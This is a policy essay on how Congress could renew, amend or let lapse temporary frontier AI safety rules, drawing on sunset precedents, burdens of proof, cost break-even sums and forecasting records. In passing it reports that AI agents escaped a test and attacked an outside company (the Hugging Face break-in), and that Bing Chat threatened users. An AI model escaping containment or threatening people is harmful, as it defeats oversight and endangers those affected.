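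In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that the AI and cryptocurrency industries spent $250 million together, and that most of their money in close races went to losing candidates. A crypto network could still advertise a win rate of about 92% because it won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the clear or likely favorite, along with 10 of the 18 competitive races. The money may still have had influence, because a legislator may vote differently to avoid becoming the next target.

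The sums also suggest that donors on both sides are spending to influence who writes the rules. If five large developers each spent about $4 million a year on compliance, $79 million would pay for nearly four years of it. A careful estimate of audit fees is therefore unlikely to change the donors' minds.

### The draft's three years and the legislators' letter

The June draft limited preemption to three years, but critics gave its sponsors little credit for the limit. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was running advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, before the draft came out. Steinhauser praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but told Roll Call that it didn't justify taking powers from the states. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states then signed a bipartisan letter against preemption, according to King.

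That letter is good evidence that the opposition was widespread and crossed party lines. But fewer than 3% of the country's roughly 7,400 state legislators signed it, and those who did were defending their own powers. To judge whether preemption does harm, Congress would also need to know which state laws preemption had stopped and what those laws would have required.

The sponsors responded with the FRONTIER Act's narrower but permanent preemption, which some critics preferred. Bullock had called the draft "net-negative as written", and he called the new bill the best AI safety bill ever introduced. He was judging the whole bill, but his reaction suggests that the draft's three-year limit had little bargaining value. This makes sense if people expected Congress to keep extending the preemption, as it has with the ban on spaceflight safety rules.

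### A cybersecurity law held up over something else

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or each other. Congress gave the law a ten-year term. Both parties support a long renewal, and a House committee unanimously approved one in 2025, but the law still expired at the end of that September, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

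Most of the delay comes from Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law and also blocked the chemical security program in 2023. He says he will support a long renewal only if it includes an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. His complaint is about the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which has the same initials as the law. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused him of confusing the two. In 2025 Paul canceled a committee meeting at which Peters expected members to take up the renewal.

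Congress has since kept the law going with short extensions, but has let it lapse twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). The latest extension came in a stopgap funding bill and runs to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). At the start of November, 35 business groups asked Congress to add a ten-year renewal to the annual defense bill. Only the House version includes one (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026).

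Paul's condition is about speech, so better data on information sharing would not have met it. A frontier AI law could face the same problem if a committee chair had a dispute with CAISI or the Commerce Department.

The lapses haven't clearly shown how much the law helps, either. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" without a long-term renewal. Companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore their protection, which one of Peters's bills would have done retroactively, so an opponent can't conclude from this that the law isn't needed. Daniel thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share, which is harder to see because it leaves no record.

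### When one case outweighs the record

On August 26, 2026, METR published its findings on the Hugging Face break-in. Two weeks later, senators were negotiating an AI safety bill. People familiar with the talks said the main reason was that an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving models might end in human extinction (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). The talks had stalled by the end of September.

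A resignation is some evidence, since the person gives up a well-paid job and may have seen things outsiders haven't, but it is still one employee's judgment. The break-in probably helped make senators more receptive, but they could retell the resignation in a sentence.

In a well-known 2007 experiment, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people gave more than twice as much to charity after reading about one hungry girl as after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. A larger replication published in 2023 found no such effect, so the finding is less settled than its popularity suggests. The research also concerned small donations rather than votes. Even so, reporters and members of Congress plainly find a story easier to pass on than a table of statistics.

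A single case sometimes deserves the attention it gets. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, and it killed more than 100 people. No federal law had required the company to test the product for safety. The case proved that this gap existed, and Congress closed it the next year. The Hugging Face break-in likewise shows that agents can escape a test and attack an outside company, but it doesn't show how often this happens or whether a federal law would have prevented it.

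How well a single case shows how often something happens depends on who picked it and from how many. Suppose a thorough auditor misses a serious weakness in 5% of audits and a careless one in 40%, and a senator thinks a particular auditor is equally likely to be either. If GAO draws one of the auditor's reports at random and finds a missed weakness, the odds that the auditor is careless rise to 8 to 1. If an advocate searches 20 of the auditor's reports and brings back one with a missed weakness, the odds are only about 1.6 to 1, because even a thorough auditor has about a 64% chance of missing a serious weakness at least once in 20 audits.

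Hardship stories need the same treatment. If the founder of a small AI company testifies that frontier rules forced her to close, a member should first ask whether the rules applied to her company. If they did, her accounts can show how much the duties cost and whether she was already running out of money. One well-documented closure would prove that the rules can destroy a company, but Congress would need a count of the companies near the threshold to know whether that closure was typical.

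Congress should let witnesses present individual cases, but it could require anyone who submits one to state how they found it and how many others they looked at. GAO could then add ten incidents and ten compliance records, both drawn at random, so that members also read about ordinary cases.

### Fixing the measures and the timetable in the law

Congress can decide what will count as success before anyone knows the results, as it tried to do with schools. The No Child Left Behind Act, signed in 2002, required states to make every pupil "proficient" in reading and math by 2014 but let each state define proficiency. Federal researchers later found that 15 states had lowered a proficiency standard between 2005 and 2007.

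A target such as "full compliance with the framework" would invite AI developers to do the same. A better measure is one the developer doesn't define, such as the share of serious audit findings repaired within 90 days. Measures also go out of date, so evaluators should be able to add new ones. They should not be able to drop old ones, because they could then quietly remove any that looked bad.

The law should also set the date the report is due. After the September 11 attacks, Congress created a temporary program in which the government shared insurers' losses from terrorism. The program was to end on December 31, 2005, and the law required the Treasury to assess it by June 30 of that year. The Treasury reported on time and opposed extending the program unchanged, because it thought this would hold back private insurance. In December Congress extended the program for two years but made insurers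 bear more of the losses and removed several kinds of insurance from it. Six months was enough time for the findings to affect the bill, although the threat of a veto presumably helped.

Good timing doesn't always protect a program. The same program lapsed at the end of 2014, even though the House had voted 417 to 7 to renew it. Senator Tom Coburn objected to an unrelated provision in the bill on licensing insurance agents, and the Senate adjourned without renewing the program. Congress restored it 12 days into the new year.

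If Congress passed a three-year law in the summer of 2027, it would expire in the summer of 2030, a few months before a midterm election and in the middle of campaign fundraising. An expiry date in the spring of an odd-numbered year would put the renewal vote further from the election and its fundraising.

### Reviewers who can read the secret files

In July 2014 the British Parliament rushed through a law that let ministers make phone and internet companies keep records of their customers' communications. It set the law to expire at the end of 2016 and ordered the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation to examine the whole field by May 2015. The reviewer is a part-time outsider, usually a senior barrister, with clearance to read secret files. David Anderson, the reviewer at the time, made 124 recommendations, including that judges rather than ministers should approve warrants to intercept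 communications. The law that Parliament passed in November 2016 requires approval from both a minister and a judge.

This process is close to what a frontier AI law needs. Parliament had to act quickly and gave itself a deadline. About 20 months before the law expired, it received advice from Anderson, who had seen the evidence. Courts and other inquiries were pushing in the same direction, so his report wasn't the only influence.

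But the reviewer can only advise. Lord Carlile, the reviewer from 2001 to 2011, repeatedly complained that the police were overusing a power to stop and search people without suspicion. Ministers curbed it only in 2010, after the European Court of Human Rights ruled against it. Frequent votes didn't help much either. From 2005 Britain could place terrorism suspects under "control orders", which restricted where they lived and whom they met. Parliament had to vote every year on whether to renew the power, and it could draw on the reviewer's reports. It renewed the power every time until a new law replaced the orders in 2011.

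Governments can also weaken a reviewer without changing the law, by leaving the post empty or cutting off its money.

| Reviewer | What happened |
|---|---|
| UK Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation | The post stood empty for about seven months in 2018 and 2019 |
| US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | It had no members from 2008 to 2012 and only one for much of 2017 and 2018; in January 2025 President Trump removed three members, which left it without a quorum |
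| Australia's Independent National Security Legislation Monitor | The post stood empty for about eight months in 2014, after the government had proposed abolishing it |
| US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress | Congress stopped funding it in 1995 but never repealed the law that created it |

The American board, which had critically examined the list of 54 cases, lost its quorum about 15 months before the first Section 702 deadline of 2026. It therefore couldn't issue a full board report when one would have been most useful.

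An AI reviewer would need a legal right to see developers' records and nonpublic audit reports, and should report directly to Congress. The law could name a deputy who takes over automatically if the post is vacant. Congress could fund the reviewer's whole term in advance so that a later budget fight couldn't end the work. None of this would stop a president from appointing someone who isn't interested in finding problems. A smaller, separate review by GAO would give Congress a backup.

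### Replies, funding disclosures and bridging extensions

A reviewer's recommendations are easy to ignore if nobody has to answer them. Bret Walker, Australia's first security law monitor, complained in his last report that the government had not responded to his earlier ones. In the United States, the Transportation Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days to each recommendation that the National Transportation Safety Board makes to the department. The Secretary can refuse a recommendation but must give reasons.

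A similar rule for the Commerce Department would require little work and would show members of Congress which problems officials had declined to fix. Congress can't realistically bind itself in the same way, but a committee could at least hold a hearing on the reviewer's report. House Democrats have been preparing a select committee on AI with subpoena power, according to LaCasse. Members of the committees that already oversee AI may resist the new committee.

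Readers of the evidence should also know who paid for it. The House requires outside witnesses to disclose federal grants and foreign government payments related to a hearing's subject, but not money from companies. A think tank funded by an AI developer could therefore testify about audits without mentioning that funding. The Supreme Court is stricter and requires most outsiders who file briefs to name anyone else who paid for the brief.

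Congress could apply the Supreme Court's disclosure rule to every submission on renewal, whether it comes from an industry group, a safety nonprofit or a professor who gets free computing from a developer. Donors could still hide behind an intermediary, so the rule should require submitters to name the original source of the money. Disclosure can also do harm if members use it as an excuse to dismiss work they dislike. A company-funded study may be right, and its data and methods are a better guide to whether it is than its sponsor.

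Short extensions have the most mixed record of these safeguards. They have kept the information-sharing law in force for most of the time since September 2025, a better result than the chemical program had. But each extension came in a bill to fund the government, so the law's survival depended on budget fights. Daniel says the long argument has also distracted people from other cybersecurity policy. The option of a temporary extension also gives Congress less reason to settle the disagreement.

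A frontier AI law could instead provide for its own temporary extension. It might extend all its provisions, including both duties and preemption, by six months if at least one chamber had passed a renewal bill before the deadline. The extension would happen only once and wouldn't need to be attached to a funding bill. A chamber could still misuse it by passing a bill it knew the other would reject, but that would delay the law's expiry by only six months.

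Congress could write a guaranteed vote into the original law to get a bill past a hostile committee chair, which a bridge wouldn't do. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 does something similar for resolutions that overturn new regulations. Thirty senators can force such a resolution out of committee, and a ten-hour limit on debate prevents a filibuster. With a rule like this, the Senate would probably have voted on the chemical program in 2023 and on the information-sharing law in 2025.

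The procedure's guarantee lasts only as long as a majority wants it, because each chamber can change its own rules. Resolutions under the 1996 law also can't be amended, which would be a problem for a renewal because evidence from audits and tests will often support keeping one duty and changing another. Congress could allow only amendments that carry out one of the reviewer's recommendations, which would also make it harder to attach a speech provision or an insurance agents' registry.

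## How to decide when the record is incomplete

A guaranteed vote and an independent reviewer would put the evidence in front of Congress, but the evidence would still have gaps. In the hypothetical renewal of 2029, Congress might have one compliance audit per developer and no adequacy assessments. Members would still have to vote, and many would decide based on what they think should happen when neither side has proved its case.

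### Three burdens of proof

A burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Congress could apply any of three to a temporary safety rule.

Under *proof of benefit*, the rule lapses unless its supporters show that it works. The best argument for this standard is that a government that makes companies spend money and open their files should be able to say what the public got in return. The standard also gives the regulator, which wants to keep its powers, a strong reason to collect good evidence. But a study of five developers would miss even a large effect about two times out of three, so Congress would usually end a rule that worked. A developer that disliked the rule could also help end it by keeping poor records.

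Under *proof of harm*, Congress renews the rule unless its opponents show that it does damage. Supporters can point out that dropping a rule that was preventing a catastrophe could kill people. Keeping a useless rule may cost each large developer a few million dollars a year, and Congress can repeal it later. The standard also puts the burden of proof on companies, which hold the invoices and release schedules. Its weakness is that a useless rule would never end, and some of the harm it did would be hard to prove, such as companies never being founded or officials relaxing because the paperwork looked good.

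Under *proof of working order*, Congress renews the rule if the risk persists and the duties operate as designed. Both can be observed within three years. A city can decide to keep inspecting fire exits without waiting for a hotel to burn down, by checking that hotels can still catch fire and that inspectors find blocked exits and get them cleared. For frontier AI, the equivalent evidence is tests of dangerous capabilities and problems found in audits that developers have fixed. But a poorly designed duty can operate as designed and still achieve little. For example, xAI's very brief framework satisfied California's law. Congress should therefore also ask for some evidence that the duty led a developer to do something it wouldn't otherwise have done.

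A sunset clause resembles a requirement to prove a rule's benefit, since the rule ends if Congress does nothing. But the clause doesn't specify what evidence members should look for, and they can apply a different standard to each duty.

Whichever standard Congress chooses, it should ask who caused the gaps in the record. When someone destroys documents, a court can let the jury assume that the documents would have hurt that person's case. Similarly, if a developer refused an auditor access, Congress shouldn't treat the missing findings as a reason to let the audits lapse. If the regulator was late, a short extension with a fixed deadline makes more sense than a long renewal, which would reward the delay.

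### The dispute over evidence standards

Researchers have had a similar argument about whether to pass AI rules in the first place. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani et al., 2024) says that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" if lawmakers pursue "highly committal policy". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that demanding strong evidence before acting can prevent governments from ever getting it.

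They argue that the existing evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat assistant had threatened users in 2023. Researchers tend to study what they can easily measure. A dangerous system can also work well for a long time. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986. Nine safe flights are statistically compatible with a failure chance of up to 28% per flight, so they were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe.

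Casper and colleagues describe how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to regard a demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay".

These examples are persuasive but selective, because in each of them the danger turned out to be real. Gene splicing proved less dangerous than scientists had feared. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health set strict containment rules for experiments that combined DNA from different species, then relaxed them in stages as scientists learned more. A good renewal process for AI rules would also act before there is proof and change the rules as evidence comes in.

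The most useful part of *Pitfalls* for a renewal is its distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, and process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, which cost less and produce the missing information. They list 15 examples, including model registration, outside risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

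By that test, most of the FRONTIER Act is process regulation. The Commerce Secretary's power to suspend a model is substantive, so renewing it should require stronger evidence. Adequacy assessments are borderline, because they begin as a way to find weaknesses but would limit what developers can do if the Under Secretary made the recommended repairs mandatory. Preemption of state law fits neither category. Its supporters should have to prove its benefit, because it stops states from trying other rules, which reduces the evidence available for the next vote.

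One objection to process rules is that the information they produce could lead to stricter rules or lawsuits. Casper and colleagues agree that it could, but reply that evidence is supposed to be able to persuade lawmakers. Fear of lawsuits also affects what companies write down. Casper and colleagues cite common legal advice that engineers be careful about describing dangers in emails, which an opposing lawyer may use in court. A law that relies on company records therefore has to specify which records companies must create.

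The two sides have since moved closer. Bommasani was a lead writer of the California report on frontier AI policy, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024. In it, Bommasani and colleagues count modeling, simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparisons as evidence, along with observed harms. They say the science of evaluating AI is too immature to rely on the kinds of trials used in medicine, and they recommend policies that generate evidence, including outside evaluations and reporting of harmful events.

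Both sides would therefore probably accept a fairly low standard of proof for renewing reporting duties, but they could still disagree about how much proof is needed to renew a suspension power or a ban on releases. The California report also leaves Congress with the problem of judging between competing simulations. If simulations count as evidence, an industry group and a safety nonprofit can each submit one, and members need to know whose assumptions have proved accurate before.

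### A break-even sum

Congress can narrow the disagreement by calculating how much the rules would have to achieve to justify their cost. Suppose they cost the country $300 million a year, which is probably an overestimate. Five large developers at about $4 million each account for $20 million, and CAISI's authorized budget adds $100 million. A two-week delay to one major release might add $130 million in lost sales, which leaves $50 million for uncounted costs.

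Dividing $300 million by the size of a possible loss shows how far the rules must reduce its yearly chance to break even.

| Size of the loss | Reduction needed in its yearly chance |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 30 percentage points |
| $10 billion | 3 percentage points |
| $100 billion | 0.3 percentage points |
| $1 trillion | 0.03 percentage points |

The smallest loss in the table matches the property damage threshold in the U.S. House bill's definition of catastrophic risk. The definition's other threshold, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, is roughly the same size in dollar terms. Federal agencies value preventing one death at about $13 million when they assess regulations, so 50 deaths come to about $650 million.

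If the worst a frontier model could do were cause a $1 billion loss, the rules would almost certainly not be worth their cost. For the rules to break even, that loss would have to be at least 30% likely each year, and at exactly 30% they would have to prevent it every time. If the loss were $100 billion and had a 1% chance of happening each year, the rules would need to prevent only three in ten such losses. Counting catastrophes could not confirm that they had, because detecting a drop from 1% to 0.7% with the usual confidence would take nearly 15,000 years with the rules and as many without them.

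A more realistic calculation includes several possible losses at once. The chances below are invented.

| Size of the loss | Yearly chance | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 5% | $50 million |
| $100 billion | 0.5% | $500 million |
| $10 trillion | 0.01% | $1 billion |

The average losses add up to $1.55 billion a year. If the rules reduced the chance of each event by a fifth, they would save $310 million a year and just cover their cost. Without the bottom row, they would save only $110 million. Whether the rules cover their cost therefore depends on an event with a yearly chance of one in 10,000, and that estimate has the least evidence behind it.

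Supporters could abuse this by imagining a disaster large enough to justify any weak rule. Members should therefore ask how each duty would prevent the disaster in question. An assessor who finds that a model's biological filters don't work might help prevent a pandemic. The June draft also requires model reports to list the languages a model supports, but it is hard to see how that would prevent a pandemic. A rule that reduces small losses by a fifth may not reduce the largest ones, so each row needs its own estimate.

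The sum also leaves out several things:

- What the public would lose if the rules delayed useful models, beyond the developers' lost sales.
- Harm to people in other countries.
- Losses from which a society could never recover, such as human extinction, which have no sensible price.
- The chance that the rules raise the risk, for example by moving safety staff from research to paperwork.
- The protection that state laws would provide anyway.
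- The evidence that the rules produce for the next decision.

### What another round of evidence is worth

That evidence can justify a short extension even if the rules' expected costs look slightly higher than their benefits today. Suppose audits produce a net gain of $400 million a year for the country if they work and a net loss of $200 million a year if they don't. Congress thinks there is a 30% chance that they work. The expected result is a loss of $20 million a year (0.3 × 400 − 0.7 × 200), which suggests letting the rules lapse.

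Suppose that two more years would show for certain whether the audits work. The extension would lose about $40 million on average, but Congress could then drop the audits if they didn't work, or keep them for eight more years and gain $3.2 billion if they did. A 30% chance of that gain is worth $960 million, or 24 times the expected loss. Even if the extension had only a 5% chance of settling the question, that chance would be worth $48 million, which is still more than the expected loss.

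A lapse would give up that chance, and restarting the rules later wouldn't recover the record for the missing years. The June draft in the U.S. House of Representatives would also end the section that requires CAISI to report each budget year on dangerous capabilities that models have or may soon acquire. Congress would then lose both the developers' reports and CAISI's warnings.

The same section would bar federal, state and local governments from using information that a developer gave CAISI under it to regulate the activity that the information concerns. A later Congress could still change the law in response to that information, since one Congress can't bind the next. But officials might be unable to use the facts that best support a new regulation, so the drafters should limit the restriction to information that developers volunteer.

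Without limits, this reasoning would justify renewing any reporting rule, because every report contains some information. The companies that wanted to keep the ban on spaceflight safety rules also said that more time would bring more experience, and Congress kept extending the ban.

Supporters of an extension should have to name a finding that would change the vote, show that it is likely to arrive before the next deadline, and explain why Congress couldn't get it more cheaply, perhaps from Illinois's audits. If nobody can describe a result that would lead Congress to drop the reporting duty, another round of reports won't help Congress decide, though it may still help officials respond to incidents.

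A second extension should be harder to get than the first. Suppose Congress thinks there is a 50% chance that the evaluators' method can settle the question, and that a method that can settle it would do so within two years 80% of the time. If two years pass without an answer, the chance that the method can settle the question falls to about 17%. Congress should then change the method before paying for another round of evaluations.

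### Asking experts

Some of the numbers in these sums can come only from people's judgment. Structured expert elicitation is a way to collect such judgments without letting the most confident person in the room decide. The organizers:

1. Recruit people with different expertise and opinions.
2. Write questions with precise outcomes and dates.
3. Have each person privately give an estimate, a range and reasons.
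4. Circulate the reasons without names, so that nobody defers to a famous colleague.
5. Collect revised estimates and combine them.

Some methods give more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers.

The way organizers combine the estimates can decide the result. Suppose five experts put the yearly chance of a $100 billion loss at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 3% and 20%. The median is 1% and the average is 4.9%. Based on the median, rules that prevent a fifth of such losses would reduce the yearly chance by 0.2 percentage points, less than the 0.3 needed to break even. Based on the average, they would reduce it by about one point, well above break-even. Congress should see all five estimates and examine the 20% expert's reasons especially closely, because the decision depends so heavily on them.

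Such forecasts call for caution because forecasters have underestimated AI progress before. A 2022 tournament asked 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives results for the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%.

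Most later forecasts also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI wouldn't solve an unsolved mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, and it seems to have solved a Millennium problem that September. Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters, but he expected AI to score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and it scored 94% by September. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but their forecasts were closer than almost everyone else's.

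Congress shouldn't respond by raising every estimate of danger, because predicting what a model can do is different from predicting how much harm people will do with it. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI not to have had large effects on employment or economic output yet. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about green technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

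Giving more weight to the best forecasters may not help. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the short-term questions and views on existential risk, so we can't use short-term accuracy to decide whose estimate of a catastrophe to trust. The median forecast was clearly better than individual forecasts, but it didn't beat a simple formula that extended the existing trend. A renewal file should therefore include a trend line beside every expert forecast.

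Panel members can also disagree widely even when their median forecast looks settled. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median forecasts for a hard coding test were low, but a quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% by 2030. Asking the same people again shows whether evidence is changing their minds. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* repeated a question about AI's effect on society by 2040 that the panel had first answered in the summer of 2025. A panel that began before an AI law took effect could answer the same questions every year until the renewal vote.

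AI could make forecasts much cheaper to obtain. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. But it lists conditional questions, about what will happen if something else happens first, among the remaining challenges. Congress needs answers to such questions, including how likely a serious incident would be if the rules lapsed. Asking a developer's model whether to keep regulating its developer would also create a conflict of interest.

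Conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if Congress renews the rules and what will happen if it lets them lapse, are hard to check because only one of the two can ever be tested. They can also mislead when they are accurate. Congress is more likely to let safety rules lapse in a calm year, so a forecaster might correctly expect fewer incidents after a lapse even if the lapse itself made incidents more likely. Asking what would happen if a coin toss decided the renewal avoids this problem. An even better approach is to ask experts about smaller things they know well, such as whether a developer would have repaired a certain weakness within 90 days without the audit.

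### An invented file from the third year

Suppose Congress receives mixed evidence in the third year of a frontier AI law. On a fixed set of hacking tasks, the best model's score has risen from 30% to 70% since the law began, so the danger hasn't passed. The other findings support different renewal decisions for different parts of the law.

| Part of the law | Findings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Developers reported 46 incidents. Warnings based on two of them led three other companies to fix the same flaw. | Permanence |
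| Compliance audits, twice a year | Developers repaired 70% of serious findings within 90 days. Half of the repaired weaknesses were new to them. The second audit each year found almost nothing. | Amendment to one audit a year |
| Adequacy assessments | Assessors finished one round. Pairs of assessors agreed on the worst weakness at two of five developers. | Extension until they finish three rounds |
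| Quarterly summaries of internal model use | CAISI read 12 of 60 and acted on none. The audits covered the same facts. | Lapse |
| The 10^26 threshold | Three models below it scored above 60% on the hacking tasks. | Amendment to add a capability test |

Incident reporting has the strongest record. Three companies fixed a flaw because of a warning they wouldn't otherwise have received, though the 46 reports don't prove that the law made AI safer. Reporting is a small burden, and the need to learn about incidents will last as long as the danger does. Even if CAISI had received those reports and warned nobody, Congress should keep the reporting requirement but change who reads the reports.

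The audits meet the standard for renewal because developers hadn't known about half of the weaknesses they repaired. If companies had already listed every weakness and scheduled its repair, the audits would have shown only that the companies were honest. That has some value, but perhaps not enough to justify the full cost. Congress would then have good reason to audit only a few randomly chosen developers each year.

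The adequacy assessments are the hardest case. Two agreements out of five could mean that the assessors' methods are poor, or that some developers have several weaknesses of similar importance. Two more rounds could help distinguish these explanations if different pairs of assessors examine the same files. Congress should write down now what it expects by the third round, such as agreement on most of the serious weaknesses. If the assessors still can't agree and developers have made few of the recommended repairs, the duty should lapse.

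The three burdens of proof would lead to very different decisions on this file. A member who demanded proof of benefit would probably keep incident reporting and the audits and end the assessments. One who demanded proof of harm would keep everything, including the 48 summaries that nobody opened. A member who asked only that the duties be in working order might keep the assessments because the assessors had delivered their reports on time. Each row therefore has to include both whether people complied with the duty and what someone did because of it.

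### Would preset thresholds go stale?

Congress could write such tests into the original law, for example by saying that it expects to renew the audits if developers repair at least 70% of serious findings within 90 days. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) favors more open-ended standards that don't fix in advance the exact information that triggers action, partly because AI systems can change abruptly and the effects can spread quickly to connected systems.

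The speed of recent progress supports this. If lawmakers in 2025 had chosen a score of 90% on FrontierMath as a sign that models had become far more dangerous, Todd's forecasts would have led them to expect that score in about 2030. Models passed it in 2026. A mathematics score might also have turned out to be a poor guide to danger.

Developers can also game a threshold. Suppose an auditor lists ten serious weaknesses and the developer repairs six, a rate of 60%. If the developer persuades the auditor to split each repaired weakness into two, the rate becomes 12 out of 16, or 75%, and the developer passes without repairing anything more. Small numbers create a similar problem even when nobody cheats, because one more repair can move a developer with ten findings from 60% to 70%.

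But leaving everything open lets supporters and opponents each choose the measure that suits them once the results are in. Flexible standards work best for a regulator that can act, observe the effects and act again next month. Congress may get one vote in three years, and members will be under pressure when they cast it.

A reasonable compromise is to make the threshold a presumption. If developers repaired at least 70% of serious findings, the independent reviewer would have to recommend renewing the audits or explain in writing why the figure was misleading. The reviewer could call a measure outdated but would still have to report its result. The auditors should decide what counts as one finding, without input from developers.

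### Should safety rules be permanent?

Some people would avoid this problem by making the rules permanent and reviewing them regularly. Aircraft makers' safety duties, for example, don't expire when Congress misses a deadline. If each renewal had a 10% chance of failing by accident, a law that needed renewing every three years would have a 59% chance of surviving five renewals (0.9⁵). Under a permanent law, developers also wouldn't have to plan around an end date, and lobbyists would have fewer scheduled chances to attack it.

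The FRONTIER Act takes this approach, but its review of the thresholds every two years shows how a permanent rule can become outdated. More efficient training could make smaller models dangerous, yet the Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If she found that the law had missed dangerous models, she could publish that finding but would have to wait for Congress to act.

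Britain's experience suggests the wait could be long, since departments there have often ignored their own reviews. As with the drug user fees, Congress could make the basic duties permanent and set end dates only for details such as audit schedules and size thresholds. Preemption should have an end date too, so that somebody has to defend it as the facts change. Letting the regulator lower thresholds, as King proposes, would make permanence less risky, but it would give officials a decision that an expiry date would have returned to elected legislators.
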